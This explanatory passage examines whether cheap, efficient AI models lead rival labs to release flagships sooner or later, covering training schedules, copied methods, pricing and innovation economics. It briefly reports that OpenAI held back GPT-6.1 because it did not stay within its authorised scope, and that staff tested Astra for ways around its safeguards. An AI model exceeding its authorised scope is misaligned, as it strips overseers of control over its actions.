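# Whether cheap, efficient AI models change when rivals release their next flagship

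## What does it mean for a rival's release to shift a schedule?

A few companies compete to build the most capable large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Each company's flagship is its most capable generally available model, which it replaces from time to time. The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached. When a competitor releases an efficient model, one close to the best available but markedly cheaper to train, to use, or both, observers tend to expect the other companies to release their next flagships earlier than planned.

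The best-known case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. R1 performed as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, as Axios reported in *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). DeepSeek also published R1's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model that others could run and adapt. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and added, "we will pull up some releases." Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reports that he went on to write that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue its research roadmap.

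The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI* took Altman's promise to mean that some upcoming products would come out sooner. BGR guessed that he meant o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. The promise is true only if at least one release came earlier than it would have without R1. A string of releases in the following weeks would not be enough, since OpenAI would have released something in those weeks anyway. How much earlier a model could come out depends on how far along it already was.

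### How a laboratory makes a flagship

A laboratory first has to gather computing power. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a single site in Texas. Building a site of that size usually takes more than a year. This stage can overlap with training, however. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI computing, thinks developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run, though this takes engineering effort.

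Pre-training follows, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data from a very large collection. Epoch AI looked at 38 language models among the largest of their time and found that the length of training runs had multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It also estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a mistake, because a laboratory is largely committed to the methods and chips it has when the run starts. Epoch AI estimates that methods become about 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing, so a laboratory that waits a year gets about 4.05 times as much training for its money.

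Suppose the laboratory wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of *t* years accumulates more computation the longer it lasts, but by the end its methods and chips are *t* years old. Its effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, is then proportional to

*t* × 4.05^(−*t*)

which is largest at *t* = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central figure, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend the longest runs reach this limit around May 2027.

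Astra seems to fit. The commentary site LifeArchitect estimates in *GPT-6* that Astra's training began around January 2026 and that pre-training ended around July, about six months later. These are an outsider's guesses, and at least one entry in the same table looks wrong. The table says OpenAI paused part of its training on 14 August, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in the past tense.

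Post-training then shapes how the model reasons and behaves, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* reports that Altman announced on Tuesday 1 September that training was complete. If Astra's pre-training ended around July, post-training took one to two months, including the pause. Laboratories also repeat this stage. The large reinforcement learning run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was meant for later versions of Astra, while the version then nearing release came out six days after the restart.

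Testing runs alongside post-training. On 7 August, 27 days before the release, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It announced that it was pausing internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, so staff were already using the model by then. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Over the following weeks, OpenAI ran benchmarks, had experts use the model to attack a hardened browser and operating system, and looked for ways around the model's safeguards. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it did this work.

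The laboratory must also prepare to serve the model to customers. It reserves chips, sets prices, connects cloud partners and installs filters against misuse. Laboratories rarely publish how long this takes, and much of it can happen during testing. It can still delay a launch because safeguards also need chips. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring in its research systems used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored. Release can take days or weeks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days".

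The effect of a rival's release therefore depends on how far along a laboratory is with its own model. If a cheap rival to Astra had appeared on 1 May 2026, OpenAI would, by LifeArchitect's dates, already have had its chips and been about two thirds of the way through pre-training. Extra chips, or a technique borrowed for post-training, could still have changed when the model was finished. If the rival had appeared on 15 August, pre-training would have been over and Astra's actual release only 19 days away, so OpenAI could not have brought it forward by more than that.

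### A difference between two dates, one of them invisible

The schedule shift is the expected release date of a flagship given that the rival model appeared, minus the expected date had it not appeared:

shift = E[release date | rival model] − E[release date | no rival model]

A shift of −20 days means the rival made the flagship come out 20 days earlier, and a positive shift means the rival delayed it. The E stands for expected value, an average over the ways things might have gone. We use an average because release dates are uncertain even to the people who set them. A bug in the training code or a bad test result can move a launch by weeks, with or without a competitor.

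We can observe when OpenAI made its next launches after DeepSeek released R1, but not when it would have made them in a 2025 without R1. Those unobserved dates are a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the event whose effect is in question. An analyst can estimate them from other launches, but only by making some assumptions.

Outsiders seldom see the laboratory's own plan, which might otherwise substitute for the missing date, and when they do, they have to take the laboratory's word for it. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, was unusually explicit about a schedule. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).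 He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day pre-training began. That seems right, but the newsletter also gives a reason to believe the schedule moved. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. No rival's model caused this delay, so it is not a schedule shift in the sense used here, but it shows how much outsiders have to take on trust even when a company volunteers both dates.

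Even an honest plan is a poor guide to what would have happened, because plans slip. OpenAI's next big model was behind schedule and over budget in late 2024, according to several reports that Nolan (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*. For example, a company might plan to launch a model on 30 March but be on course to slip to 20 April. If a rival's release then alarms the company into cancelling other work and launching on 30 March, the launch is exactly on time, but the rival's release has shifted it by −21 days.

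### Releasing sooner and finishing sooner

A negative shift can have two different causes. In a pull-forward, the developer releases a finished or nearly finished model earlier than planned. In a development speed-up, the developer finishes training its next model sooner than it otherwise would have.

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model on 1 March and plans to release it on 30 March, and a rival releases a cheap model on 2 March. However much money or talent the laboratory has, it can't release its model before it is finished, so it can move the release forward by at most 29 days, even if it drops everything else scheduled for the month. Only 28 of those days could be a response to the rival, whose model appeared on the 2nd. If ten days of safety tests remain and the laboratory insists on completing them, the most it can gain is 18 days.

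Now suppose the same laboratory has another model in training, due to be finished on 1 September. Releasing its finished model early, in March, does not change that date. If the laboratory learns a better training method from its rival, or moves chips over from other projects, and finishes on 1 July instead, it has sped up development by two months. A speed-up makes a new capability exist sooner, and later models may come sooner too, whereas a pull-forward only gives the public earlier access to a capability the laboratory already has.

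The two are hard to tell apart from outside. A flagship that appears three weeks "early" could reflect either, and a lab has little reason to say which. Altman's wording in January 2025 suggests pull-forward, since he spoke of moving releases and continuing a research roadmap.

How far a company can move a release forward depends on its stock of finished, unreleased models, which varies a great deal. Astra left almost no room, since its first release came two days after Altman announced that training was complete. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, according to an October post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. A company holding such a model could in principle respond to a rival by releasing it months ahead of plan, without having sped up its research.

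### Cheap to train, or cheap to use

"Cheap" can mean that a model costs little to train or that it costs customers little to use, and DeepSeek claimed both for R1. It said it had used only a fraction of the chips that leading Western companies rely on for training. It also said that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task (NDTV, 2025).

Low training costs and low prices can occur without each other. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the start-up Magic claims to have matched the base model of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less computation, for roughly half a million dollars. A base model is the result of pre-training, before post-training makes it useful, and Magic's comparison relies on its own measurements of how well the models predict unseen text. If the claim holds up, it is a striking reduction in training costs, but customers can't infer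 the price of a finished product from it.

Prices can fall without any new training. OpenAI cut prices on its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that it could go lower, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI seeks to accelerate fundraising ahead of Anthropic IPO, sources say*. A low price may reflect an efficient model or a company's willingness to accept thinner margins for a while. List prices can also mislead because developers usually pay per token, a fragment of a word, rather than per job. Astra, for example, launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per job if it uses fewer tokens.

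A rival's low training cost suggests that better methods exist, which affects how fast a laboratory can develop its next model. A low price threatens the laboratory's sales now, so it is a stronger reason to quickly release whatever is ready.

### Which model counts as the next one

In ordinary use, a "next generation" model is a flagship that its developer presents as a major new step, such as GPT-5 after GPT-4, rather than an update within a series. The developer therefore decides what counts, and it can change its mind. In March 2024, Altman spoke of releasing a GPT-5-like model "called that, or not called that". By February 2025, Nolan reports, he was describing GPT-5 as a system that would merge OpenAI's GPT models with its separate reasoning series, o1 and o3, and he said that GPT-5 and an intermediate model, GPT-4.5, were both "weeks/months" away. A forecaster who had bet in 2024 on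 the date of "the next generation" could have argued that it meant o1, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

Updates make the count even harder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented Astra as a new generation in September 2026, held back its successor, GPT-6.1, later that month because it did not stay within its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, and released GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6.2 became OpenAI's most capable model, and so its flagship, although its name did not mark a new generation.

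One could ignore model names and count new rounds of pre-training instead, but outsiders seldom have the information to do this. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed a set of OpenAI measurements as rare transparency. They show how well the company's base models predict code, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The series also includes an internal model with an evaluation date but no release date.

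A single model can have several release dates. In late June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. The public launch was set for 9 July, according to ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026). The release date differs by about two weeks depending on whether it marks the first outside users or the public launch, and in many cases a rival could plausibly bring a release forward by no more than that. Since a flagship is a model on general offer, the later date is the natural one to use, provided that the estimated date without the rival also refers to general availability. Otherwise a laboratory that responds to a competitor with a limited preview, but opens the model to everyone on the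 day it had always planned, will seem to have moved its schedule when it has only added a preview.

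## How can a cheap model bring the next flagship forward or push it back?

A rival's cheap model can change the date of a laboratory's next flagship through at least six channels. For a well-funded laboratory near the frontier, they look roughly like this:

| Channel | Next flagship comes | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a finished model early | earlier | days to weeks, or months if the laboratory has been holding the model back |
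| Moving staff and chips to the flagship | earlier | days to a few weeks |
| Copying published methods | earlier, or on the same date but better | about 40 to 55 days for a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency; nothing if the laboratory already had the method |
| Price pressure on revenue and funding | earlier or later | a few weeks for a flagship a year away |
| Redesigning the flagship to match the rival | usually later | weeks to months |
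| Diverting effort to cheap models | later | days to weeks |

The effect sizes are partly simple calculations and partly guesses, and none was measured from an actual release. One rival can also trigger several channels at once, some bringing the flagship forward and others pushing it back.

### Releasing a finished model early

A laboratory can respond to a rival's cheap model fastest by releasing a model it has already trained, so the effect on flagship timing depends a lot on whether laboratories hold back finished models, and why.

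Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, a newsletter post from early 2025, gathers opinions on whether AI companies were holding back models, and why. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost everyone had a model at o1's level internally. The policy writer Dean Ball passed on a rumour that Google and Anthropic had models at least as good as o3. Hendrycks said companies had a reason to wait, because methods were improving so quickly that another month or two would make a model better and cheaper to run. The newsletter adds that the companies may have wanted a more polished product, and that Anthropic may not have had enough servers for a reasoning model.

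A cheap rival makes it riskier for a laboratory to delay its next flagship, because customers can switch. But a rival's low price won't bring the launch forward if the laboratory is holding the model back because it doesn't have enough servers to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran short of servers for its own model, Kimi K3, and had to pause new subscriptions within days of the release in July 2026.

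There is little evidence that American laboratories hold trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor advances. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, finds that the order of some releases fits this theory but that no public evidence confirms it. Anthropic did hold Mythos back, but that doesn't show whether a cheaper rival would have led it to release the model sooner.

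### Moving staff and chips to the flagship

A laboratory can also finish a model sooner by taking people and chips off its many other projects. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for 22.6% and 12.3% of this kind of spending.

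If a laboratory divided its spending as OpenAI does, moving a ninth of the other spending to final runs would double what goes into them. If a run had 90 days left and twice the chips made it twice as fast, it would finish 45 days early. A laboratory is unlikely to gain that much, because the extra chips may be in a different data centre and large clusters lose some of their speed to coordination. A 25% increase in speed seems more realistic, and would cut the 90 days to 72.

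A laboratory uses its experiments to decide what to put into its next run, so taking chips from them for the current flagship will probably delay the following one. The laboratory could instead take chips away from serving customers. But Emberson and Sevilla (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*) found in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply, so the laboratory would have to turn some customers away just as a cheap rival is offering to serve them.

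### Copying published methods

DeepSeek described many of its methods in technical papers. Researchers at OpenAI, Meta and other companies then studied its model to learn how it ran so cheaply, according to a report in The Information quoted by Second Thoughts. The number of days such a lesson could save depends on how fast effective compute is growing.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI has given a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times for the same figure. If methods also become 3 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, and after *t* years it has grown by a factor of 15^*t*. A laboratory that copies a method worth a one-off factor of *k* skips the time that ordinary growth would have needed to deliver the same factor. Call that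 time Δ. Then 15^Δ = *k*, so

Δ = ln *k* / ln 15

For a 1.5-fold gain this is 0.405 / 2.708, or 0.150 years, which is about 55 days.

The figure of 5 is reasonably solid, but the 3 is shaky and probably out of date. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces the 3 to a 2024 paper whose data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly cover pre-training. Epoch AI's dashboard gives no figure for methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses about 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He adds that his guess could change from day to day.

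Other estimates vary just as widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a factor of 2 to 6. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed.

Luckily the answer in days is less sensitive than the inputs, because the formula uses logarithms. Here is what a copied method is worth, in days, if compute grows 5 times a year:

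| Yearly improvement in methods | 1.2-fold gain | 1.5-fold gain | 2-fold gain | 10-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 32 | 71 | 122 | 404 |
| 3 times | 25 | 55 | 93 | 310 |
| 6 times | 20 | 44 | 74 | 247 |
| 10 times | 17 | 38 | 65 | 215 |

Any single gain is worth fewer days when progress is faster, since the laboratory would soon have reached the same point anyway, and more days when progress is slower. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world as a whole because other companies still use most of the world's AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. If the two laboratories' computing power could grow only 2.5-fold a year, and methods improved 3-fold a year, a 1.5-fold gain would be worth 73 days instead of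 55.

All of this assumes the method is new to the laboratory. If the laboratory already had the method or an equivalent, it gains nothing. If its own researchers would have found the method three months later, only models trained in those three months benefit. Methods already improve threefold a year, or 1.5-fold every 135 days, and that rate includes what laboratories learn from each other. A rival's paper therefore moves the schedule only if it brings an improvement beyond that rate.

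Outsiders can rarely tell whether a method was new to a particular company. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei praised DeepSeek's "genuine and impressive innovations" in V3, the base model under R1. The innovations concerned how the model stores its intermediate results and how it uses mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Second Thoughts took the praise to suggest that the big American laboratories had not privately made the same advances. Amodei was more careful, writing that laboratories would soon apply DeepSeek's methods "to the extent" that they hadn't already discovered them.

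Amodei also argued that V3's training cost was no lower than the existing trend predicted. With costs falling by a factor of about 4 each year, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much to train. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by a factor of about 2, so a training cost 8 times lower would have been on trend. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, and he declined to give the exact cost of his own model, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the comparison. If he is right, though, the methods in V3 were worth far less to a leading laboratory than the public reaction implied.

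Companies may differ a lot in what they know. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold over the period it covers, while the computing power that different developers need for the same capability varies by a factor of up to 61. A method already known at one company could therefore save another months of work. Methods may also work differently at scale. According to an investor discussion that Second Thoughts cites, methods that work on a cluster of 2,000 chips may fail on one of 10,000. Other methods bring larger gains at scale. Ho describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

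A laboratory with less computing power can gain more from an open-weight rival by training on the rival's answers, which is loosely called distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho reports that a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94.3% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97.3%. He thinks distillation might reduce the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though he calls the evidence patchy. A threefold saving would be worth 103 to 148 days if methods improve between 10 and 3 times a year. The benefit wouldn't be immediate, because even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day it came out would need a new training run, which Ho estimates would take about three months.

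### Time saved or a better model

The laboratory also saves the 55 days only if it wants the same model sooner. It could instead keep its release date and release a better model, and Amodei thinks laboratories will do something close to that.

He starts by observing that spending more on training produces better results, fairly predictably. He supposes, for example, that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. New methods act as what he calls compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, the 40% model costs $5 million instead of $10 million. Laboratories regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10.

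Amodei says a company that doubles its efficiency will still spend the full $10 million rather than save $5 million, because a more capable model is worth so much more. In his example, each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so doubling efficiency at the same budget adds about 6. He therefore expected American laboratories to use DeepSeek's methods in the multi-billion-dollar training runs they were already planning, and to get better models for the same money.

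Spending since then has been mostly consistent with Amodei's argument. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training frontier models growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, even as methods have improved. One exception is GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, as a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains. Amodei's argument is about budgets and says little about dates, and a laboratory with a fixed budget could still use part of an efficiency gain to shorten a training run. But if he is right about what laboratories want, copying a method should mostly make the next flagship stronger, which release dates alone would not show.

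Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask what the same kind of gain does to leaders and followers. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer invests in computing power:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ turns dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better methods raise *f*ₐ. Either improvement makes a given level of performance cost less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a given budget buy more performance, which helps everyone, including the developer with the most money (the performance effect).

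For example, suppose a leader spends $100 million on a run and a follower spends $10 million. If efficiency per dollar improves 4 times a year, the follower reaches the leader's current performance after about 20 months. By then, the leader's $100 million also buys ten times as much, so the leader is as far ahead as before. On this view, a rich laboratory that can use the same methods need not rush its next flagship when a cheap model is near the frontier, since releasing it on the planned date should restore the lead.

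Pilz and colleagues list several ways this can fail. Developers don't have equal access to better methods. OpenAI published the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4 in 2023, so advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and people changing jobs, which tends to protect leaders. Performance ceilings help followers. Once a task needs no better model, the leader's extra performance is worth little to customers, so followers effectively catch up.

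Some customers already seem not to need a flagship for everyday work. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Releasing a flagship earlier wouldn't win those customers back, so a laboratory that wants to keep them has more reason to build a cheap model of its own.

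### Redesigning the flagship to match the rival

Copying can also delay a model if it involves a new architecture, because a laboratory usually has to start pre-training again to use it. A post-training technique, such as R1's, can be added to a model whose pre-training has finished. Amodei thought that adding R1's technique to a strong base model was probably very cheap.

Whether a restart pays depends on how far the run has got. Suppose a run needs *T* months, *s* months have passed, and the new method makes training *k* times as efficient. If the laboratory carries on, it finishes at month *T*. If it restarts and aims for the same capability, it finishes at month *s* + *T*/*k*. The restart is faster only if

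*s* < *T* (1 − 1/*k*)

If a training run takes six months and a new method makes training 1.5 times as efficient, a run with the new method takes four months, so restarting saves time only during the first two months. A laboratory that restarts after one month finishes a month early, while one that restarts after four months finishes two months late, plus the weeks its engineers need to get the method working. If the laboratory follows Amodei's logic and uses the full six months again to get a better model, restarting after four months delays the model by four months.

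That makes a late restart look like a bad idea, but a laboratory may feel it has no choice if the model in training will be worse than a rival that costs a fraction as much. In January 2025, some leaders at Meta reportedly worried that this would happen to the next version of Llama. A laboratory might instead keep the model and adapt it, for example by training a smaller version or teaching it to answer in fewer tokens. That would more plausibly take weeks than months.

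It is hard to say how often any of this will happen to a leading laboratory. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. With that lead, the model in training will usually be more capable than the cheap rival, so the laboratory has little reason to start over.

### Price pressure on revenue and funding

A laboratory pays for training with revenue and investors' money, and a rival's cheap model can affect both. Anthropic expected to end 2025 with $4.5 billion in revenue and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, according to reporting that Epoch AI uses. That implies expenses of about $9.7 billion, of which $4.1 billion went to training. Investors therefore covered more than half of the expenses. A cheap model that took a tenth of Anthropic's sales that year would have cost the company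 $450 million, about 11% of its training budget, and one that also scared off investors could have cost it much more.

Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* argues that profit margins on frontier models could fall dramatically if six or more companies can offer them. Within eight days in July 2026, Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot all released models that came close to the best at lower prices. SpaceX's Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Taboga also thinks margins could erode at companies that depend mostly on selling access to models. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time, and both had raised vast sums on the assumption that owning the frontier would be profitable. If margins fall, a laboratory that raised money on that assumption might have to cut its next training run.

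In the optimistic case, lower prices bring in so much new use that everyone earns more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that Citadel Securities found falling token prices driving more usage and higher overall spending on AI. Morgan Stanley also expects cheap Chinese models to increase total demand for computing power. Revenue at Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

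More spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean more profit for the laboratories, though, because their costs also need to fall almost as fast as the market price. A laboratory that charges $10 for a million tokens costing $4 to produce makes a profit of $6. If a rival forces it to charge $5 and its costs don't change, it makes $1 per million tokens and must sell six times as many to earn the same total profit. If it also halves its costs to $2, it makes $3 and only has to sell twice as many. Nvidia gains from the extra tokens in both cases.

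The best public numbers on usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to models from many companies. Taboga estimates weekly usage in trillions of tokens, counting separately the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four US laboratories | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
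| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Over the eighteen months, the four laboratories' usage grew nearly fortyfold while their share fell by almost two thirds. Both camps can cite those figures as support, but the timing of the decline is more informative. The four laboratories lost only two percentage points of share in the year after R1 appeared. Nearly all of the decline came in the first half of 2026, when many more cheap models were available. So if R1 hurt the American laboratories' sales in its first year, these figures don't show it.

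A laboratory's share of tokens can also differ widely from its share of spending. A study of OpenRouter data from mid-2025, which Taboga cites, found average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held in July 2026, and every model except the four laboratories' closed ones sold at the open price, the four would have had 23% of the tokens but about 70% of the spending. Prices have surely changed since, so the 70% is only an illustration.

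Data from one marketplace can show that developers who find it easy to switch will do so when the price gap is large enough, but not what customers with subscriptions or long contracts do. As Ho points out, most people who use Claude probably don't get it through OpenRouter. Some of the growth may reflect OpenRouter's own popularity. The figures also don't include margins or show what usage would have been without the cheap models.

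A cheap model also has to beat the fall in prices that laboratories already plan for. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls 5 to 10 times a year, so a rival that halves the price is only about four to five months ahead of schedule. R1 was a much bigger surprise because it cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1 released four months earlier. At the usual rate, a drop of that size would have taken 17 to 25 months.

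Changes in a laboratory's finances affect its next flagship less than later ones. Epoch AI estimates that a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so money lost today mostly affects models from 2028 onwards. Laboratories can shorten this lag by renting existing chips. If lost revenue slowed the growth of a laboratory's training compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, the laboratory would be 22 to 33 days late in reaching the effective compute it had planned for a year from now. The delay would be 22 days if methods improve tenfold a year and 33 days if they improve threefold. A boom in demand also takes time to speed up releases. It brings in money for future chips, but in the meantime serving the new customers takes up existing chips that the laboratory could use for its next training run.

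### Diverting effort to cheap models

A lab that is losing customers on price may decide to build a cheaper model before its next flagship. Several did so within two days in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at half the cost of the previous versions for its top business customers, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, and xAI promoted its Grok 4.7 on value for money. Mills says AI companies are shifting their focus from having the best model to cost, although she notes that the industry has long cut prices to win customers.

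Building a cheap model probably diverts few chips from the flagship, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can take very little computing power. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the original BERT for 3% of the computing power. Staff are harder to replace, and those who prepare, test and launch a small model are often the same ones the flagship needs, so a crowded release calendar could plausibly delay the flagship by days or weeks.

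An efficient model can offset some of that effort by freeing chips for training. If a laboratory uses half its chips to serve customers and a new model needs half as many chips per token, a quarter of all its chips become available for training. This gain disappears once usage doubles, which would take about two months at OpenRouter's recent growth rate.

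## What does the economics of innovation races predict?

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition makes companies innovate faster. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) describes three positions. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that companies with few competitors innovate more. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that they innovate less, and Scherer proposed in 1967 that innovation peaks somewhere between monopoly and fierce competition. Evidence from many industries gives some support to each position.

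The positions differ largely because they assume different things about who leads, by how much, and what the leader stands to lose. A cheap model can change all of these, so we can't predict from theory alone whether it will bring a rival's flagship forward or push it back. Some of the theories address how much a company invests in its next product, which is relevant to a development speed-up, while others address when it launches a product that is nearly ready, which is relevant to a pull-forward.

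### What a leader stands to lose

Arrow pointed out that a company with a successful product competes with itself when it launches a better one. Suppose a laboratory earns $100 million a month from its flagship and would earn $130 million from the next. Launching adds only $30 million a month, because the new model replaces the old one's sales. A newcomer that took the same market would gain the full $130 million. Economists call this the replacement effect. It gives a leader little reason to hurry, as long as the leader keeps earning its $100 million while it waits.

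In their 1982 reply, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that condition and assumed that a newcomer will get the innovation if the leader doesn't. Suppose the leader would earn $130 million a month if it got the innovation first. If the newcomer got it first, the newcomer would earn $70 million and the leader $40 million, a smaller total because they would compete on price. Getting there first is therefore worth $70 million a month to the newcomer and $90 million to the leader, so the leader will outspend the newcomer.

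This argument works best for a prize such as a patent, where the highest spender is sure to win and can then exclude everyone else. No laboratory can stop others from building a comparable model, or preempt a cheap model that is already on sale. If the argument applies to AI at all, it gives a laboratory a reason to hurry when it expects a rival model, before that model launches. A study of the weeks after the launch would miss this effect.

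Once the cheap model is out, it reduces what the laboratory can earn from its old flagship, and probably from its next one too. Suppose the old flagship earned $100 million a month before the cheap model came out, and the next one would have earned $130 million, a gain of $30 million. If the cheap model cuts those figures to $60 million and $120 million, the gain from launching rises to $60 million, and the laboratory has more reason to invest. If the cheap model is good enough for most customers, the next flagship might earn only $75 million, and the gain shrinks to $15 million. Whether the laboratory has more or less reason to invest therefore depends on whether the cheap model takes more income from the old flagship or the next one.

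Goettler and Gordon describe a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and his co-authors in which fiercer competition can either increase or reduce investment in innovation. Two companies are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100, a laggard earns nothing and level companies earn 40 each. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level companies to 10, a level company gains 90 instead of 60 by pulling ahead, so it invests more. A laggard gains only 10 instead of 40 by catching up, so it invests less.

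When competition is mild, laggards catch up quickly and level companies are in no rush to pull ahead, so companies are level most of the time and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is fierce, there is usually a leader and a discouraged laggard, so more competition slows innovation. A graph of innovation against competition therefore looks like an upside-down U. Aghion and his co-authors found suggestive evidence of this shape in the patents of British industries.

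On this account, a cheap AI model spurs a laboratory most when it has caught up with that laboratory. One that is still several months behind would mostly discourage other laggards. But the theory assumes that a company one step ahead never innovates, which is plainly untrue of AI laboratories. Goettler and Gordon built a similar economic model in which leaders do invest, and the upside-down U disappeared because the leader innovated faster as competition increased.

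### What another week is worth

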